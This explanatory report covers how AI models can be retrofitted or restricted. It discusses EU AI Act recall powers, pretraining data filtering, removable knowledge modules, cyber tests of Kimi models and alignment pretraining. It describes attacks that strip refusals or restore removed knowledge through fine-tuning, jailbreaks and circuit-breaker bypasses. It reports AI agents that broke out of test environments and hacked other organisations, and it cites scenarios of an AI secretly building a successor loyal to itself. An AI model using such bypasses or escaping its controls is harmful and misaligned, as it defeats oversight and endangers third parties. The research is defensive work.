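A provider that relies on an exception must disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. Since both documents are about data, the Commission was probably thinking more about copyright than dangerous abilities. The passage does not exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from reducing that risk once the deadline arrives, but the provider may not have to retrain the model to do so. Under the guidelines, measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk, and a classifier guard on a hosted model might qualify.

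It is also unclear when unlearning counts as "not possible". A developer that has kept its training data can always retrain without the offending part. Approximate unlearning is much cheaper than retraining, but a court might have to decide whether suppressing knowledge is enough. The guidelines wouldn't settle this, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the Commission can demand

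Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The clause on withdrawal does not contain this condition, though every request must be necessary and appropriate.

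A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore proportionally larger for small developers. It would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

An evaluator needs a model's weights to find out whether a safeguard would survive fine-tuning. Under a July 2026 regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission can demand the weights and any access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

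In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its first tool of choice. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also make a provider's promise to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

An early test of the new powers involves AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission had only requested information from the two companies, although it could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission may also lack the staff to pursue many cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the enforcement office's planned staffing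 and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

### Recalling a file

A company can comply with a recall of a hosted model by blocking European users or switching the model off. It is much less clear what recall means for weights that people have already downloaded. Article 3 of the Act defines the recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. The definition covers systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and doesn't mention models.

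The provider of an open-weight model can't achieve any of these outcomes alone, but the definition covers measures aimed at them. The provider might therefore comply by taking down its official file, asking hosting sites to remove copies, warning the users it knows about and publishing a repaired version, even if many copies kept running.

Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to make the same request of everyone who holds a copy. Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face is the provider, and the site is not.

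CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, proposes giving sites that host AI models duties of their own. It cites DeepSeek, whose app Italy banned within 72 hours while the weights stayed free to download. Such duties would make a recalled model harder to find and might stop middlemen from offering repackaged copies on those sites. But CEPS acknowledges that files also spread through mirror sites and torrents.

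### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

People who modify a model can become providers themselves, and Article 93 then applies to them. The European Commission considers them providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the computing needed to train many language models:

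training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and the formula counts a token again each time the model trains on it. For example, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares it with three invented projects that fine-tune all of the model's weights.

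| Modification | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 100 examples | 250,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000017% |
| Learning to summarise contracts from 10,000 examples | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |
| Learning a neglected language | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.67% |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so the last column depends only on the number of tokens. Even the language project, which would be large, would use a fiftieth of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

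A fine-tuner who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took can instead use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. All three projects fall below these figures too. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test, so most people who make models derived from Qwen probably have none of a provider's duties.

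The amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Of the three projects, removing refusals uses the least computing, and people who edit the weights directly may need no training at all. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that stripping the safeguards from a very advanced model significantly changes its systemic risk. That argument would be hard to make about the small models that people most often modify. The model in the example was trained with less than a tenth of the computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

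The original provider keeps some responsibility for what others do to its model. The Commission gives duties to people who cross the threshold on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A provider assessing the systemic risk of an open-weight model would then have to consider what happens after somebody removes its refusals with a small, cheap modification.

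Fine-tuned versions that stay on a developer's own servers may be easier to deal with. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights could matter in deciding who has modified a model. OpenAI keeps that control when customers fine-tune models through its API, so it might remain the provider of their versions.

### The United States and China

The United States had no comparable federal law as of December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would come too late for weights that are already public. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. This could give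 developers a reason to keep repairing a model after release, at least while they host it and can control it.

China already requires some retrofits, and providers must make them without waiting for a regulator's request. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The duty applies to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API, so it can cover a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model. It doesn't cover people who run a downloaded copy only for themselves. Illegal output includes political content that the government forbids, so a correction under this rule may not make a model less dangerous.

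## Does keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining last longer?

If a regulator orders a developer to repair a model that has already learned something dangerous, a little retraining may undo the repair. Data filtering avoids this by removing dangerous material from the data before training. An attacker who removes a filtered model's safeguards finds little dangerous knowledge in it and has to train it on the missing material.

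*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public test of this idea. (Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.) The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had left out of the training data.

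### Choosing what to leave out

The main collection held about 410 million English web documents, far too many for people to read, so the researchers built two automatic filters.

The first is a list of 6,178 terms. A language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, and the researchers discarded any that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The filter flags a document that contains at least two terms from the list. Many of the terms are obscure, such as "hemadsorption", but the list also includes "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so the filter could flag a news story about the pandemic. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

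The second filter is a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that scores only the documents the list has flagged. It removes a document if any passage has a danger score above about 1%, so it too tends to remove too much. With a threshold of 50%, it would have removed under 1% of the web documents.

The models were trained in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material with many more scientific papers. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list in both phases and removed 8.42% of documents in the first and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first phase, but in the second it added the classifier, which kept many harmless documents that the keyword list alone would have removed. This lowered the share removed to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents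 more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Looking up keywords takes almost no compute. Even the most compute-intensive version, which used the classifier in both phases, added only 0.83% to the compute needed to train a model.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP and found a weakness in the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Three other language models got more than half of the questions right when shown only the possible answers. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a second version of the test in which the model never sees the four options together. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own and counts the most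 probable as its choice.

The table shows the results for both versions. General ability is the average of four standard tests.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords in both phases (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then keywords and classifier (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

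Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing on the second version, but on multiple choice it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The researchers suspect that the remaining advantage is largely skill at multiple-choice tests, which a model can have without knowing the subject.

Filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities. The strong filter lowered general ability scores by half a point on average, including a 1.7-point drop on the broad exam MMLU. The weak filter seems to have improved the model, but nearly all of that gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes models better.

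These models were small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions. The unfiltered one started with only a moderate amount of biology knowledge, because the researchers had stopped training when it could answer about half of the full WMDP test.

### Retraining on the missing papers

To test whether the effect of the filtering would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They tried attacks that changed all the weights as well as ones that trained only small adapters.

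The filtered models learned something from this, but their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's. By comparison, fifteen passages were enough to almost completely undo unlearning with RMU, and other defences added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack was a hard test of the defense in one respect, because the WMDP questions came from the same body of papers. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on 80,000 of the documents the classifier had scored as most dangerous, and the models learned less from these than from the papers. A real attacker might have to settle for a worse collection than the papers. Someone who wanted to teach a model to help with an actual weapon would also need expertise to choose the texts.

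The attack used little compute, though. Three hundred million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of what the models had trained on, and thousands more steps would cost an attacker little. Filtering has lasted much longer than any other safeguard tested at this scale, but O'Brien and colleagues did not find the point at which a filtered model catches up, so their experiment gives only a lower limit on how long filtering lasts.

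Besides leaving facts out, the researchers had a language model write false versions of the dangerous papers, some subtly wrong and others absurdly so, and mixed them into the second phase of training. This slightly slowed later fine-tuning on the multiple-choice test. On other tests it didn't help or made matters worse, perhaps because the false papers still taught the model how biologists write, which helps with guessing.

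### Filtering and circuit breaking compared

The researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a dangerous subject. They also tried a variant that trains the model to withstand disturbances of that activity. The comparison is unusually fair because all of the models had the same design and nearly the same training.

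| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Answers scored separately | Filtering, slightly |
| Sixteen solved questions added to the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| A jailbreak found by automated search | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbing the model's internal activity | Circuit-breaking variant on multiple choice, filtering on separate answers |
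| Fine-tuning on dangerous papers | Filtering, by a wide margin |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Filtering |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the answer | Neither |

The Wikipedia result matters most for ordinary users. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model to summarise contracts might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, probably without ever noticing, but it can't do so with a filtered model.

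Developers can also combine the two methods. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to solved examples in the prompt and to disturbances of its internal activity, with similar results on the other tests. A developer releasing weights could reasonably do both, since circuit breaking takes little compute compared with pretraining, but should expect the circuit breaking to stop working before the filtering does.

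### When the answer is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the dangerous papers and had a language model write a question about each one that would be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

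This is a serious limit because many people now run models as agents, which can find such papers online. Filtering protects best where the information is hard to find, or where the task depends on knowledge spread over so many texts that a search finds only fragments.

### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2025, developers of leading models had begun to mention data filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it had removed or how it had measured the effect. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the work is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups. Biderman added that the companies that could afford it keep their pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

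Two of those companies have published some figures. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic. They scored every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

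(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

It is hard to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding harmful documents by testing them on examples written by a language model. The best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of what to look for. But when they used this method as a second check after a smaller classifier, the trained model knew slightly more about weapons than it would have without any filter. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the invented examples. A developer might therefore choose a filter based on a misleading test and find out only after paying for the training run.

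OpenAI's result is weaker still. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but its scores were about what its general ability would predict.

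OpenAI's intervention was very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so its result shouldn't be read as a failure to replicate. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, halving the data still leaves fifty from which to learn it. OpenAI also compared two different models, whereas the other studies trained matched pairs. Its result is therefore good evidence that thinning out a subject achieves little, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing it.

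Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, simulating an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. For biology, they trained the model to browse the web and answer questions, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing considerably raises scores on biology tests. An attacker with these resources would have little trouble supplying the knowledge that filtering removed.

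A more precise filter might remove more of a subject while discarding less harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, whereas the other studies removed whole documents. In principle, a developer could then remove only the passage on making a virus more contagious and keep the rest of the paper, which may be mostly harmless.

### Knowledge in removable weights

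Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge. A company that wants one version for vetted virologists and another for the public would have to train two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, which the research firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but the training software freezes the general weights and adjusts only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

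One training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model, because each module can be on or off. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the same data at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. It also resisted later retraining about as well. The difference between keeping and deleting a module grew with the size of the model.

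This approach is attractive for retrofitting because a developer could decide to remove knowledge after release. If people began to misuse a hosted model for virology, the company could delete the virology module the same day without a new training run. But it would need to have chosen virology as a category before pretraining and labelled the data well, because the general weights would presumably still learn from any virology paper it had failed to label. With open weights, the developer would have to delete the module before publishing them.

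Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't show how much deleting a module would reduce a model's help with a real task. Some dangerous abilities may also depend so heavily on general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate the two. Results from the largest model whose developer has published the effect of a filter suggest that hacking may be one of these abilities.

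### Kimi K3 and its filtered successor

Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the British and American government testing centres evaluated it before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

In one test, K3 had to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the flaws. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,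 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no one defending it, so real networks should be harder to attack.

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, as Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reported that day.

In late October the company announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related data from the training. The newsletter writer Andreas Maier gives the fullest account of how in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Maier writes that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software as its later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in its mid-training data (selected text a model learns from late in pretraining) and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is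 rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint, and three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. The table combines Maier's figures with two from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

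| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The new training would have raised the score by 57 points without the filter and raised it by 48 with it, so the model still gained about five-sixths of the new hacking ability, presumably along with general coding skill. An attacker can also easily make more attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, an 81% success rate within three attempts would mean a 42% chance on each, and two more attempts would raise the success rate to 94%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller.

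AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that it argued open models also help defenders check their own software. On Moonshot's own test, the filter did move K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. The company deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, since the figures make its filter look weak.

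A British government test in December was less reassuring. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. About five months after the US government forced Mythos 5 offline, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that did about as well on these tests. K3.1 Pro had still not surpassed the newest closed models, so Moonshot could say it had kept to its aim.

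### Why the later filter leaves K3 as it was

Moonshot did its filtering while training K3.1 Pro, so the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded didn't change. Those copies still have whatever K3 had learned about hacking by July.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which suggests that the company did not repeat the main pretraining run. If so, K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 knew about security, and the filter only limited what it learned afterwards. The Kimi case would therefore be a poor test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, which kept the material out from the beginning.

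Someone planning an attack today has no reason to prefer K3, because its filtered successor is much better at attacks. K3 matters more as a starting point for further training. Moonshot's unfiltered version reached 90.5% through further training of K3, and a well-funded group could attempt the same with the security data left in. This would take a lot of computing power, since K3.1 Pro's gains came from a large amount of extra training.

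A cheaper route would be to fine-tune K3.1 Pro on what Moonshot removed. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether that restores the missing 9.5 points or how many steps it takes. Removing knowledge may hold up less well against fine-tuning for hacking than it did for biology. An attacker who wants to teach a model virology needs good papers and has no quick way to check the model's answers. An attempt to break into a program either works or doesn't, so a model can learn from practice without an expert's help. Public hacking competitions supply exercises, and Wallace and colleagues used them to train gpt-oss in this way.

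### Is filtering enough?

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, has become more worried about relying on filtering. In autumn 2026 he warned that companies were treating it as a robust solution, even though an attacker with the weights can still train the model on the missing subject or put the material in the prompt. The study had reported both problems, but O'Brien now thought it should have placed more emphasis on what filtering fails to stop. A robust open-weight model would be unable to learn a forbidden subject, or to reason about it when someone supplies the text. Nobody knows how to build one, and O'Brien thinks it will take new science more than larger versions of known techniques.

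In 2025 O'Brien argued that supplying a dangerous paper in the prompt was a minor threat, because a person who can find the paper can read it without a model's help. That was plausible when models were mostly chatbots, but by autumn 2026 O'Brien, who already knew how to program, was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock. This changed O'Brien's mind, because a capable agent might likewise do a great deal for an attacker who has the right papers but lacks the skill or time to use them. If so, a filter of the same quality protects less each year, because each new generation of models can do more with what it reads.

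Some who replied disagreed. One argued that companies which advertise filtering tend to publish weak models under the name of a strong one, so there is little to fear from them. O'Brien offered K3.1 Pro as a counterexample. The critic doubted that it was as good as its scores and expected the published weights to be worse than the version Moonshot was showing off. The British results have since made the model hard to dismiss. Another reader had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were presenting it as a robust solution. The question is fair, since Moonshot claimed only a reduction. A third reader had grown more optimistic about filtering over time.

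One reply pointed to narrower models as an alternative. Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, had asked at a hearing in October why models for specific public-sector tasks need to learn from everything. A narrow model's training data would be easier to filter because its users wouldn't need most of what was removed. But people build on foundation models because of their breadth, so this approach suits a government department choosing a tool better than a company hoping for millions of users.

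When *Deep Ignorance* first appeared, several readers wondered whether a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from the general biology and chemistry it was allowed to keep. The evidence so far is mixed. In the GRAM experiments, the protection grew with the size of the model, the opposite of what you would expect if those readers were right, but the largest model had only 5 billion weights. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, and it exploits software very well even though much of the relevant data was removed from its later training. The subject may matter as much as the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Much of virology consists of such facts, but breaking into software depends heavily on understanding code, which any good coding model has to learn.

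### What it costs to filter an existing model

The most compute-intensive filter in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83% to the compute needed to train a model. Applying the same filter to an existing model means training a replacement, which takes 100.83% of the original compute, about 120 times what the filter would have added the first time.

Training one of the 6.9-billion-weight models took about five days on 128 specialised chips, or some 15,600 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $31,000, including roughly $260 for a filter. A $476,000 computing contract paid for all the researchers' pretraining runs. A small company could afford to retrain one such model. A model at the 10²⁵ FLOP mark, where the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, would take over 300 times as much computing, or around $10 million at the same price. The developer would then have to repeat the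 post-training and safety tests.

The leading companies train new models anyway, so few would retrain an old one just to filter its data. They can filter the next model's training data at little extra cost and wait for that model to be ready. For a hosted model, this works as a slow retrofit, because the company can move users to the filtered model and shut down the old one, using classifier guards during the months in between. Customers with fine-tuned versions would have to fine-tune the new model from scratch, if the company still allows it.

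Waiting achieves much less for an open-weight model, because the old weights and models derived from them stay in circulation. A safety vector taken from a separately trained model wouldn't work on them.

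## Can good behaviour be built in during pretraining?

Leaving a technical subject such as virology out of the training data does little to stop a model from writing phishing emails, insulting its users or deceiving its developer, because these are tendencies rather than knowledge. Developers usually correct them in post-training, but later fine-tuning easily weakens these corrections. Several research groups have therefore tried to teach good behaviour during pretraining, hoping it would last longer.

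### Labelling the bad text

The approach goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of the training data for toxicity (insults, threats and similar language), then put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence. When someone used the model, the software supplied the "good" label for the model to continue from.

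Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sentences are rude and the classifier catches 45 of them. An ordinary model would be rude about 5% of the time. Only 5 of the 955 sentences labelled "good" are rude, so a model prompted with that label would be rude about 0.5% of the time. It would also have learned grammar and facts from the 45 sentences a filter would have removed.

In the experiment, using the labels throughout training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues found that adding the labels late, after ordinary training on half or nine-tenths of the data, worked less well. On a second task, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. The models had only 124 million weights, and the study did not test whether later fine-tuning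 would undo the good behaviour.

### Rewriting, refusing and explaining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, and changed the training text itself. The researchers rated web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the harm. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The language model turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a refusal with reasons. It then turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics of the subject.

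The researchers also scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam tries several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

Maini and colleagues compared the result, SafeLM, with a model trained on ordinary web text. Both models had nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, and afterwards both refused nearly all harmful requests. But after the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and SafeLM with 8.4%.

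The table shows how this figure changed as they added each ingredient.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

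The ingredients were added one after another, so the table can't show which would help most on its own. The last step also depends partly on how people run the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave SafeBeam out, so 20% is probably a better guide to how an open-weight version would behave. But the markers had to be added early. When the researchers added them only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths fine-tuning.

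### Why clean text is not enough

Surprisingly, training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything (second row of the table). Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Beyond Safe Data*: a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. They invented a small world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful question is which drug would cause a given injury. They removed every text that answered such a question and trained a small model on the rest. The model could still learn that drug B causes heart failure, which is useful to know as a side effect. It also learned from harmless examples how to work back from an effect to a drug. It combined the two, and after harmless fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of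 the harmful questions.

Removing every mention of an injury brought that figure close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A more successful method inserts a short safety verdict into the training text at regular intervals, so that the model learns to judge what it has just written and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". After harmless fine-tuning, this model answered 2.2% of the harmful questions and 75.0% of the ordinary ones correctly.

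*Beyond Safe Data* also tested the method on real web text with a model of SafeLM's size. The resulting model withstood both harmless and harmful fine-tuning better than a model given safety training only in post-training. However, the paper assumes that attackers can reach the model only through a company's servers. Someone with the weights might be able to make the model continue after an "unsafe" verdict.

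### Can toxic text help?

If a model needs some exposure to bad text, a developer might do better to add it than to remove it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity, as it writes, away from the direction associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a model trained with no 4chan text and one trained with 10%.

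| Correction after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic but was easier to correct. The most impressive result came from weak steering, which lowered its toxicity score to 16.3 with almost no loss of general language ability and still beat strong steering of the clean model. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 2.6 but greatly reduced its general language ability. Steering became less effective when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

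Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has more concepts than separate directions to store them in, so the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, then moving 5 units away from toxicity also moves the model 4 units away from informality. At a similarity of 0.4, it moves the model only 2 units. In a toy experiment, a concept overlapped less with others when the training data contained more examples of it. The researchers therefore expect training on toxic text to give toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer can then suppress with fewer side effects.

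This is good evidence that cleaner data doesn't always make a safer model. It is a weaker argument for adding toxic text to an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model has to do the steering. Without any correction, the 4chan model was the worse of the two, and the study did not test whether the corrections would survive further fine-tuning.

### When to introduce safety data

Maini and colleagues used their rewritten pages and refusals from the first day of training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later start would work better in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of SafeLM's size on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the safety material immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. All the models then had the same post-training, so the model that never got the safety material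 shows roughly what post-training alone achieves when pretraining uses safe text.

The best time to introduce safety material depended on how people ran the model. With ordinary software, models that first got the material after 20% or 60% of training were generally the safest, and those that got it at about 20% stayed safest after harmless fine-tuning on maths. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked better, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning marker meant. Starting early did not make the models less capable. They averaged 37.2% on general tests with safety material from the start and 36.1% with none.

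Sam and colleagues suspect that a model trained on refusals before it has a good grasp of language learns only shallow rules. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the models that started training on safety material earlier were also trained on more of it in total. But the amount alone can't explain the results, since the models trained on the most safety material weren't always the safest.

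### Text about well-behaved AI

Developers want models that refuse harmful requests, but they also want models that don't deceive them or resist being shut down. The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that do these things, and a model told that it is an AI might imitate those systems.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether good behaviour can be built in during pretraining, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They took their ordinary model from *Deep Ignorance* and trained others with different amounts of text about AI. To measure behaviour, they wrote 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

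The ordinary model chose the bad option in 45% of the scenarios for which the researchers had also written training documents. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Adding documents in which an AI faces such a choice and behaves well lowered it to 9%. These documents made up about 1% of the training data and helped about as much on scenarios they didn't cover, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51% on the covered scenarios and made no difference on the others.

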